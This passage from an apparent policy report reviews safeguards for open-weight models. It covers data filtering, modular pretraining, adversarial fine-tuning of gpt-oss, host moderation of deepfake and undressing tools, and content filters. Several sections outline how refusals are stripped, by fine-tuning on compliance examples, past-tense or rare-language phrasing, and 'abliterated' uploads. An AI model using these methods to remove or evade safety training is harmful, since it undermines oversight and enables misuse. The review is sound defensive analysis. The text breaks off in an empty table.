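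O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a two-stage filter. The first stage was a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", which a language model had drawn up from about 24,000 biology documents. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. The rest went to a small classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a document was to contain dangerous material. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

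The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion word fragments. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the most strictly filtered model, they did not use the classifier and removed every document that the word list had flagged, about 8% of the main training set.

O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models knew with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. The questions were easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. Their general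 knowledge and everyday reasoning showed no clear decline.

Filtering therefore takes relatively little computing power. Losing useful knowledge along with the dangerous kind may be a bigger problem, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it as a possible drawback. The report also notes that filters make mistakes, partly because internet text is in so many languages and partly because the same passage can be harmful in one setting and useful in another. A falling score on ordinary biology suggests that the filter is too broad, while a good score on the risky questions suggests that it is too narrow. The developer needs to run these tests on small models first, because correcting the filter after the main training run means paying for the run again.

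### Why refusals are easier to remove

After a model has learned its general abilities, developers fine-tune it to refuse certain requests. They reward answers that people rate as helpful and harmless, and add examples of attempts to trick the model, paired with the refusals they want. This fine-tuning costs little compared with the original training, and it stops many casual users from misusing the model.

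A model that refuses to explain how to grow a virus still contains the explanation. O'Brien and colleagues quote research by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities and mostly adds a thin "wrapper". This wrapper is easy to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several attacks that remove it, including one that needed only about a hundred training examples.

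Refusing is a single habit that covers many subjects, so training a model on a few examples of compliance can weaken its refusals on all of them. Restoring missing knowledge requires finding documents that contain it and training the model on them until it learns the material. That knowledge is made up of many separate facts, most of which appear in only a small part of the training text.

Refusals can also fail when nobody has changed the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users have got past them by phrasing a request in the past tense or in a language that is rare in the training data. Sometimes the training did not properly cover the request. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that when AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. Developers should also check whether a model refuses people who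 have good reasons to ask, as happened to Hugging Face's staff during the break-in at their company.

### Making safeguards resist tampering

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard holds up when someone deliberately changes the model's weights. Researchers usually measure it in fine-tuning steps. In each step, the training program runs a small batch of text through the model and adjusts the weights slightly.

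Several methods are meant to add this resistance to a finished model. Unlearning trains the model to suppress a subject. Circuit breaking, a related method, trains the model to scramble its internal signals when the subject comes up. Neither has held up well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, reports that the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods lasted only several hundred steps when outside teams attacked them.

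O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million word fragments of risky biology text, and the models still showed substantial resistance. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the earlier defences withstood. The Singapore document and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both cite a tenfold advantage for filtering, but they appear to be citing this same experiment, not independent evidence.

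The researchers also fine-tuned the models on harmless encyclopedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' knowledge of risky biology did not increase. A clinic that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own paperwork therefore can't accidentally undo the safeguard, because the model never learned the risky material.

Ten thousand steps is not many for a determined attacker. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would probably cost about a hundred dollars to rent. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They think good training material would be harder to get. The biology documents they used came from a project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material might take rarer expertise. However, as with models whose refusals have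 been removed, once one group uploads the altered model, everyone else can use it.

The argument about scarce material also applies better to some harms than to others. A developer can remove nude pictures from an image generator's training data, for instance, but anyone who wants to restore the model's ability to generate them can easily find more.

Filtering leaves a larger gap when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a summary of a scientific paper containing each answer. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the summaries, but no defence withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Models can realistically obtain such text, since many AI products now search the web by themselves. The researchers argue that a person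 who can find the paper can also read it, and so gains little from the model. That argument is less convincing for a beginner who has found ten papers and needs someone to explain how they fit together. Filtering therefore protects best when the dangerous information is hard to find.

Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. When other teams removed toxic text from their training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs some exposure to rudeness or manipulation to learn to avoid it, but gains no such benefit from knowing how to modify a virus. They also tried training models on falsified biology, hoping that wrong facts would be harder to replace than missing ones. The false material didn't improve on filtering, and often raised the filtered models' scores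 on the risky questions.

These results all come from small models that were not trained as chatbots, and a better attack might succeed where the tested ones failed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes safeguards built into open models as promising but at an early stage, and warns that companies may not use them without stronger incentives.

### Hacking skills and ordinary coding

Most people never need information from a model on how to make a virus more infectious. Hacking is harder to separate from useful work, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it.

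Moonshot tried to separate them in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. Moonshot then compared several models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

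| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have scored about 57 percentage points higher than its predecessor. The cuts removed fewer than ten of those points, about a sixth of the gain. They did a bit more to reduce marginal risk, because they moved the model from slightly above the rival open model to slightly below it. On this test, an attacker therefore had no reason to prefer Moonshot's model to the rival. But the released version was still more than twice as successful as K3.

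The effect may have been small partly because Moonshot removed the documents late in training. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model builds on the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Removing documents at that stage cannot erase what K3 had already learned. K3.1 Pro is therefore a poor test of the method O'Brien and colleagues used, in which the model never saw the material.

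The jump from 33% to 81%, though, came from training that Moonshot says it had cleared of attack material, so late filtering doesn't explain it. Either the filter missed a lot of that material, or practice at ordinary programming and problem-solving taught the model most of what it needed. The second explanation seems more likely, given how well the model codes. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

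If a model's hacking ability comes from general coding practice, removing more training data would start to remove abilities that programmers pay for and defenders need. A developer could test this by training two versions from scratch, one with attack material and one without, and comparing them on hacking and bug-fixing. But a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so few companies will want to do it twice.

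### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable parts

AE Studio, an AI research company, has worked with Anthropic on a way to produce versions of a model with and without sensitive knowledge from one training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called GRAM. It adds small groups of extra weights, or modules, throughout the model, with one set for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the virology module is switched on and does much of the learning, while the general weights are often kept fixed. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of what the model learned about virology. A developer could publish the model without the module and keep the full version for vetted laboratories.

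Roland and colleagues first tried this on a tiny model trained on children's stories, each labelled with a topic. When they deleted a topic's module, the model predicted stories on that topic about as badly as a model that had never seen any. They then trained a model with 800 million weights on web pages, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. Fine-tuning on the sensitive material then restored little of the lost ability, whereas it restored almost all of it in a model treated with an unlearning method.

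The method also worked better than filtering when labels were incomplete. The researchers removed the labels from half the training data, as might happen in practice if nobody had checked every document. A filter lets an unlabelled virology paper through as ordinary text. GRAM keeps all the modules on for unlabelled text, and much of what the model learns from virology papers is still stored in the virology module.

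The results held for models of up to 5 billion weights, and the gap between the kept and removed subjects widened as the models grew. But Roland and colleagues measured this gap relative to a model of the same size trained on everything. In absolute terms, larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. A developer deciding whether to publish needs to know how much the stripped model can still do, which the gap does not measure.

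Kimi K3 has more than 500 times as many weights as the largest model in these experiments. The researchers measured how well their models predicted text about cybersecurity, which is very different from building an exploit, so they haven't shown that the ability to hack can be separated from the ability to code. They also haven't worked out how to turn a modular model into a chatbot that follows instructions. Anthropic calls the results preliminary, has not used GRAM in any of its products, and is not sure it ever will. Amodei still cited the work as promising in his July statement on open models.

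### Attacking a copy before release

Before releasing an open model, a developer can test the most dangerous modified version it can make, as well as the version it plans to release. Tests of the release version only show how the model behaves for people who don't modify it.

OpenAI tested how an attacker might modify gpt-oss, its first open language models since 2019, before publishing them in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the larger of the two models by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with little effect on its other abilities.

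For biology, they then trained this copy to use a web browser and gave it expert material, including laboratory instructions with mistakes that another model had inserted for it to find. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the public version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered copy scored above the human expert baseline. A developer who tested only the public version would have learned almost nothing about the model's knowledge of biology.

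The altered copy was still worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. It also scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's biology tests. SecureBio, an independent nonprofit, ran four further tests and found that the copy did about as well as o3 on average. It scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1, an open model that was already available.

Hacking practice helped much less. The researchers trained a copy of the model on 264 puzzles from security competitions, but any improvement on professional-level puzzles was too small to distinguish from chance. No version could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures happened because the model mismanaged its time, struggled with its tools or gave up on good ideas too early, rather than because it lacked security knowledge.

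OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company used the results to answer two questions. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to the company's "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help in creating a known threat. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even OpenAI's best training methods had not brought the model to that level. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well.

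This test was far more demanding than checking how often the public version refused, but it still depended on judgement. OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same hostile training, so it probably underestimated what they could do and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But the researchers used fairly simple tools and limited training data, and they did not try teaching the model the biology that OpenAI had filtered out, so a determined attacker might have got further. OpenAI, which wanted to publish the model, also set the danger level and decided whether the model had reached it.

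The tests also suggest that weak filtering may not help much. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, but not for its closed model o4-mini. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well on biology. This is compatible with the results of O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove every relevant document, because a model trained on half as many copies or accounts of a fact may still learn it.

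A worst-case test also goes out of date as training methods improve. Moonshot's later training more than doubled Kimi's score on its hacking test, while OpenAI's attempt a year earlier had barely improved gpt-oss. The two companies used different models and tests, and Moonshot was building a product with the resources of an AI company, but the comparison suggests that a model can be made considerably more capable than testers find at release. If scores are still rising when the testers run out of time or money, the developer has not found the worst case. If the altered copy turns out to be too dangerous, the developer's remaining choices are to filter the training data and retrain, delay or stage the release, or keep the weights private.

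### Telling later builders about the remaining risks

Some risk will remain after this work, and the people who adapt the model need to know about it. Developers usually describe a model in a document called a model card, which appears beside the download. Writing one takes very little effort compared with the other measures, but many model cards are not much help.

*Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) examined 265 documents that discussed ethics, out of 2,347 collected from GitHub and Hugging Face. About half described ways the model might behave badly, but only 28% advised developers building on the model on what to do about it. The share across all model documents must be lower, because the study excluded those that did not mention ethics.

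Most of the advice to builders was vague. About 30% of the recommendations were to assess the risks of their own use, and another 15% were to fine-tune the model further, usually with no explanation of how. A third were even more general, such as learning about the risks or taking "appropriate" measures. Only 22% were for measures as specific as screening the model's inputs or outputs.

Developers have an excuse for writing general warnings, because they can't foresee every use of an open model. But Gao and colleagues found identical passages in the documentation of many different projects, and thought some general warnings worked more like disclaimers. Telling people who build on a model to do their own safety testing makes them responsible for it without giving them the means to do it.

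A few developers did better. One language model's documentation included short pieces of code that readers could run to see the model's gender bias. Bark's developers released a program for detecting speech generated by Bark.

For the clinic, a useful card would include a warning that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals, a set of test requests to run before and after fine-tuning, the original model's results for comparison, and the name of a content filter that the developer had tried with the model. The clinic could run the tests and add the filter in an afternoon. If its version answered requests that the original had refused, the clinic would learn this before patients used it.

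Developers have good reason to leave some details out of what they publish. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the documents that their filter removed, and Wallace and colleagues described their hostile training only in outline. But a warning that fine-tuning weakens refusals doesn't help people who want to remove them, because those people already know it.

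## What hosting sites and API providers can do

A model card only helps people who read it and want their product to be safe. Hosts and API providers can also act against people who don't. A host sees who uploaded a model, how they described it and how often people download it. An API provider sees each request and answer, and usually knows which account sent the request, so it can apply nearly every safeguard available to the developer of a closed model.

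Some companies, including Hugging Face, both distribute model files and run models for users. Hugging Face runs more than a million small web apps called Spaces, where visitors can try a model in their browser. Requests made in a Space pass through the company's own computers.

### Checking and removing uploads

A host can check a model before publishing it, or publish it immediately and act on complaints. Checking first is hard for the largest host, Hugging Face, which has more than 3 million models, according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. An uploader's description may be false, and testing a model means running it. A host that tests whether an image generator produces sexual images of children may itself create illegal images. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes inspecting the model's weights and internal signals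 instead, but leaves controlled experiments for later work.

Hosts therefore act mostly after publication, and they have milder options than deletion. They can gate a model by requiring people to sign in and accept conditions before downloading it. For a stricter gate, they could also require proof of age or of a research position. This suits a model with a small legitimate audience, but it fails as soon as one approved person shares the file, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA.

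Hugging Face had no policy for deciding when to restrict a model in 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan board known for far-right hate, then let it post there more than 30,000 times. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) recounts that the company's chief executive first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let visitors run it with a click. Under that arrangement, researchers studying hate speech could still have downloaded it. Staff later blocked all access to the model.

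Deleting a model's listing does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. To stop people from uploading the same file again, a host can keep its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and compare new uploads with a list of banned hashes. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash, so this method catches only exact copies.

### What the rules cover

Hugging Face's policy bans sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, any sexual content involving minors, and models designed to break into computers or write malicious code. The word "designed" makes the last ban hard to apply. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the site had more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed their refusals. In October the company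 took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. In November it still hosted the same uploader's other GLM-5.3 without refusals, which had no such phrase in its name, though an attacker might find both equally useful.

A ban on all models without refusals would be easier to apply, but would also remove models that people want for lawful work. When intruders broke in, Hugging Face's staff needed a model that would read real attack commands. GitHub, a general site for sharing software, faced the same difficulty earlier. Gorwa and Veale describe how it developed policies for exploits and for hacking tools that defenders also use, and only later had to deal with models for making deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people).

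Civitai specialises in image generators and also lets visitors make pictures on the site. Until May 2025 it banned showing real people in a sexual or suggestive way, but the rule covered only the pictures on display, not what a model could produce. Someone could upload a model of a named actress as long as the sample pictures showed her clothed.

Hugging Face's rules on real people were less clear. The policy that Hawkins and colleagues examined for the study described below banned content published without the consent of the people represented. They thought this probably covered any model of an identifiable person. In its 2025 article *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, the technology news site 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade such models. Moderators are unlikely to apply a rule consistently if careful readers cannot agree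 on what it bans.

### Models made to depict one person

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a kind of fine-tuning that takes little computing power. It trains a small add-on file and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. With about 20 photographs of someone and a powerful consumer graphics card, a user can train an add-on in as little as 15 minutes. An image generator can then use it to show the person in the photographs in any scene.

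*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) first counted such models on Civitai by collecting every model tagged "Celebrity" by its uploader, which almost always meant a model of a real person. By December 2024 there were 34,439, and they had been downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted women. Not all the targets were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

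To compare the two hosts, the researchers then searched them for variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of open image generators, and dropped those with few downloads. They read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 variants to judge which were meant to depict real people.

| Model family | Depicting real people on Hugging Face | Depicting real people on Civitai |
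|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because on Civitai the researchers counted only LoRA add-ons, the type people most often use for this purpose. But Hugging Face had almost 200 such models, despite a policy that probably banned them.

Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not tell how many of the models were used to make sexual images. About 5,000 of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and only 77 were tagged "nude", but Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags. Download counts also don't show how many people were harmed, because one download can lead to thousands of images or none.

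Two findings suggest that a host could do a good deal. First, all the "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975, so banning the most active accounts would have slowed the supply. Second, the researchers found no models designed to make photorealistic images of children. Civitai banned such models outright and reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models tailored to child abuse imagery. It enforced that ban much better than Hugging Face enforced its rule on consent.

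### Where Civitai's models went

Civitai tightened its rules on real people under pressure from payment companies. It first stopped uploaders from earning money from likenesses of real people and made that material harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. Its card processor still cut it off from 23 May 2025. The day before the cutoff, Civitai announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove all models and images of real people, even innocent ones. It called the change a requirement for continuing talks with "specialist payment partners". *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) reported that new laws in the US and Europe also played a part.

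Payment had also been the weak point of the spam shops, but they needed a bank to sell anything, and people who share models for free don't need one. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Users had already begun organising on the chat service Discord to save them. 404 Media found more than 5,000 such models on Hugging Face, under names such as "Test model" that revealed nothing about their purpose. The users saving the models had built a separate website where people could look up a deleted model and find the new copy.

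Searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would have turned up none of these copies, so the ban made the models less convenient to obtain. But the reporter found them by looking up Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models on the archivists' site. The list included the files' hashes, which Hugging Face could probably have used to find exact copies too. The year before, a group of Hugging Face executives had called deepfake pornography made without consent a "massively harmful practice", according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. In June 2026 Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that the site also had tools for making fake nudes of members of Congress and a senior judge.

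Other Civitai users moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site. In July 2025 it too restricted pornographic and celebrity models because of pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment companies can therefore also put pressure on the next commercial site that users move to, but they have much less influence over an archive that charges nothing.

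*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied a 4chan board where people name someone or send a photograph of them and ask strangers to make sexual images of that person. Over 41 days in early 2026, the researchers identified 24,105 such images and videos. A small group made much of this material, and the most prolific member made 780 items. Users also shared fine-tuned sexual models, which the researchers found were difficult to remove permanently from the internet. Even deleting a model does little to stop someone who can't find or run one if a stranger will make the image for them.

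The same study found that about 56% of the targets were not celebrities, compared with under 5% in earlier research on other sites. Part of the difference may be due to the choice of sites, since one of the main ones in the earlier studies allowed only celebrities. But newer tools can also alter a single photograph without anyone first training a model of the victim. A rule against models of real people therefore doesn't cover a general photo editor that will undress anyone.

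### When the host also runs the model

Hugging Face's Spaces include many such photo editors. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, examined the most popular Spaces that generate images or video, using a language model to check each Space's code for signs of a safeguard. Only 3% checked the finished output, and none checked the user's text or photograph. Most of the Spaces with a safeguard used a program supplied with Stable Diffusion that returns an error message if a finished picture is sexually explicit.

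The researchers then gave the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces an AI-generated photograph of a woman with a plain request to remove her top, and seven complied. Stan (2026) points out in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

To find out what people wanted from these tools, Bouchaud and Semenzin published their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but always returned an error. In a week they received 1,081 different requests. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual ones asked to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph. About 7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 50, targeted a minor.

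The researchers consider the 73% a minimum, because they had not advertised the Spaces for sexual use. That may be too confident. Someone who got an error might have reworded the request and tried again, so that it was counted twice, and people with ordinary photos to edit could have used better-known tools instead. The researchers also could not tell how many of the people in the photographs were real. But even if the true share were half as large, Hugging Face's computers would still be handling a great many of these requests.

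In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), US Senator Maggie Hassan questioned Hugging Face about the findings. The letter mentions reports that the company considered it technically impossible to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. Spaces are programs written by many different people, so a single filter might not work for all of them. But Hugging Face could test the apps instead of reading every user's requests. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reported in August that the group had built a prototype that tests apps automatically and had used it to find Spaces that could undress people. Hugging Face could then require the author of a failing app to add a filter, or switch the app off.

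European authorities might not leave the choice to the company. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service and the media regulator. The European Parliament had also approved a ban on AI systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making such images, due to apply from 2 December 2026.

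### Screening requests and watching accounts

An API provider can run a content filter on a model's inputs, its outputs, or both. These filters don't depend on the model's own refusals, so they still work if someone has removed those refusals.

A filter's usefulness depends partly on how common misuse is. Suppose a provider handles a million requests a day, 100 of them from fraudsters, and its filter catches 90% of the bad requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 90 bad requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. On AI Forensics' test Spaces, about 60% of all requests sought to sexualise someone in a photograph. More than 99% of the same filter's flags would be correct there. The accuracy figures are invented, but the comparison shows why automatic blocking makes much more sense for a photo editor than for a general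 writing service.

The account histories that Narayanan and Kapoor wanted companies to monitor are more useful to a provider when misuse is rare. For example, one account might ask for hundreds of slightly different letters from the same bank, and staff could read a sample before deciding whether to close the account. In comments to NTIA, Hugging Face listed monitoring, limits on requests and the power to block users among the benefits of offering a model through an API.

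Closing an account achieves little if its owner can quickly open another, so providers can use customer checks to make that harder. A provider might ask individuals for a phone number and a payment card, and companies for their registration details and a description of their product. Fraudsters can still use stolen cards. The provider could reserve identity checks for riskier work, such as automated hacking tests. When the customer is an app developer, one account may carry requests from thousands of people the provider hasn't checked. The developer can attach a code to each user's requests so that the provider can block one person without cutting off the whole app.

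A company that can see abuse may not act on it. Civitai's image generator once ran through OctoML, a company that received users' requests and made the pictures on rented Amazon servers. 404 Media found that OctoML executives had said some of those pictures "could be categorized as child pornography".

### One model with different safeguards

Any company may run an open model, so protection can vary widely between services that offer the same one. Z.ai's screening and monitoring of GLM-5.3 cover only its own service. Another provider can offer the model with only its trained refusals, or upload a version with those removed. An evaluator therefore learns little about the safety of a given service by testing the downloaded weights, and nothing about the safety of other services from a good result on Z.ai's.

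The reach of all these measures depends on how much open-model use goes through API providers. Download counts don't measure this, because one downloaded copy may serve a million customers or sit unused. A model's hardware requirements are a rough guide. The largest language models are expensive to run, so users turn to providers, but image generators are much smaller. Cui and colleagues note that SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, needs 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have, while the video generator Wan2.1 needs 24. Even so, Bouchaud and Semenzin state, without giving a figure, that people typically make fake nudes with online services, because these require no technical skill. If so, API providers could do more about this harm than the small size of the models suggests.

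### Privacy and wrongful blocking

Many people choose an open model so that nobody can read their requests. A provider's logs may contain medical details or company secrets that a thief or an employee could misuse. In its comments to NTIA, Hugging Face said that the privacy risks of using these models come mainly from APIs that store what users send. A provider can reduce the risk by deleting ordinary requests after a few days and keeping only those its filter has flagged, but it would then miss a patient fraudster whose requests each look harmless on their own. AI Forensics measured misuse in its experiment without recording account names or internet addresses, but a provider that wants to ban someone has to know who sent the request.

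Filters and takedowns also affect lawful work. Hugging Face warned that API filters can block researchers acting in good faith, while other people easily get around the filters. Civitai's ban covered models of public figures in any setting, including two of Vladimir Putin that people could have used for satire. 404 Media reported that Hugging Face removed two models that made Xi Jinping sing but left similar ones of Joe Biden. Hosting sites would help people who upload satire by giving clear reasons for each removal and a way to appeal. An appeal is too slow for security staff responding to an attack, so a provider would have to approve them beforehand.

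### Moving to a less strict provider

A customer banned by one provider of an open model can take the same requests to another company running the same weights, whereas a ban by the developer of a closed model ends the customer's legitimate access to it. Strict providers may also lose honest customers who are tired of false alarms, which gives each company a reason to filter a little less than its competitors.

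Moving to another provider is not always easy. A provider that advertises its lack of filters still needs chips, card payments and a way for customers to find it, and Tensor.Art's change of policy shows that payment companies can influence such a provider. A large customer may have built its product around one company's service. The clinic with the AI assistant has no reason to move, since it wants the filter to work. Providers could best help customers like the clinic by switching filters on by default and asking anyone who wants them off to explain why.

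## What application builders can do

An API provider's default filter has to suit every business that uses the service, from a game studio to a clinic. The company building an application can be more specific because it decides what the product is for and usually knows who will use it. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) points out that content suitable for a cybersecurity research tool could be deeply harmful on a mental health service. The builder therefore has much of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor argued a model lacks.

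Safeguards in an application protect mainly against carelessness. They also stop some deliberate misuse, since a fraudster using a legitimate company's writing app has to get past its filter. But someone who builds an app to make fake nude images from people's photographs will leave the filter out.

In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy experts to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. The participants focused on well-meaning builders and misuse by people with little skill. In the 2025 proceedings, François and colleagues argue that careless deployment and casual abuse account for many of today's most pressing AI risks.

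### Choosing a model and setting its limits

Suppose the clinic is choosing a model for an assistant that answers patients' questions about appointments and recovery after routine operations. A small model that does this job well costs less to run than a leading one and is less useful to anyone who wants to misuse it. François and colleagues advise builders to compare models on published safety tests. The clinic should also read the model card and check that it is downloading the developer's own version, not a copy that someone has altered to remove the refusals.

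Next, the clinic needs to list the outcomes it must prevent. The list might say that the assistant must never recommend a change of dose, reveal one patient's details to another, or leave a patient who mentions suicide without a way to reach a person. It lists outcomes rather than topics because, if the clinic banned the topic of suicide, a patient in danger would receive a stock apology. François and colleagues warn that such refusals can themselves do harm.

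### How a content filter works

*Llama Guard* (2023) describes an early content filter, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned to sort messages and answers into risk categories. Builders could change the categories, but François and colleagues found that adapting filters of that generation usually took extra work and testing.

Most of the open filters released in 2026 let builders supply their own rules, as Ponak explains in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*. Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral, needs three things: an instruction about how strict to be, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text or image to check. The filter calculates a raw score for answering "yes" (y) and another for "no" (n), and combines them into a result between 0 and 1:

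s = e^y / (e^y + e^n)

If the two raw scores are equal, s is 0.5, the usual threshold for a flag. A builder who lowers the threshold catches more harmful content but also flags more harmless content.

The clinic could check whether an answer recommends changing a dose. It could also check whether patients' messages concern the clinic's services, and refuse those that don't. This second check would catch kinds of misuse nobody had thought to list, and the clinic would lose little by refusing unrelated requests, such as writing a poem. *SingGuard* (2026) acknowledges that a filter relying on a list of prohibited content may label a risk safe if the builder's rules don't cover it. In Ponak's experience, Shieldstral does better with detailed rules than with terse ones.

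Some filters, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, reason in writing before they decide. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it for subtle cases where speed matters less. Calvi and colleagues compared filters on rules unlike those in Shieldstral's training data, using F1, a measure that combines how much harmful content a filter catches with how many of its flags are correct. The 20-billion-weight version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1%, and Shieldstral, with 3 billion weights, scored 91.3% without the delay of written reasoning.

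A builder who runs an open model can also attach a filter to the model's internal signals, which a customer of a closed model normally can't reach. *PGuard* (2026) describes one such filter, which checks an answer while the model is still writing it. Of the harmful answers it detected, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text, early enough for the application to stop the answer. It slowed the model by less than 4%.

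### False alarms

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If an application receives 100,000 requests a day, 100 will be harmful, and the filter will catch 95 of them and miss five. It will also flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests. That makes 1,094 flags a day, or about 11.5 for each harmful request caught.

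If a reviewer spends a minute on each flag, one day's flags would take about 18 hours to review. The company would need more than two full-time reviewers. They would find nothing wrong in about ten of every eleven flags, and might stop reading carefully.

The company could instead block flagged requests automatically, but then 999 harmless requests would fail every day. Someone who makes 100 harmless requests would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block if the errors fell at random. In practice, they fall more heavily on some people than others. François and colleagues give the example of Perspective, Google's filter for online comments, whose early versions rated comments as more toxic if they contained words such as "Muslim" or "gay". Those words had often appeared in abusive comments in its training data. At the clinic, a nurse who asks about overdoses might be wrongly blocked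 every day.

A second, slower filter can reduce the number of wrong flags. Suppose it rechecks the 1,094 flags, clears 90% of the wrong ones and keeps 95% of the correct ones. About 100 wrong flags and 90 correct ones would remain, which one person could review in a morning, but the application would miss about five more harmful requests. ROOST, a nonprofit that distributes free safety tools, says pairing fast and slow filters is often the better strategy for busy platforms.

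The 1% rate is realistic for simple requests but optimistic for ordinary conversation. *PGuard* reports how often five other open filters flagged messages that the researchers treated as harmless, and how well the filters recognised harmful requests in 17 languages:

| Filter | Simple instructions flagged | Real chat messages flagged | F1 in 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
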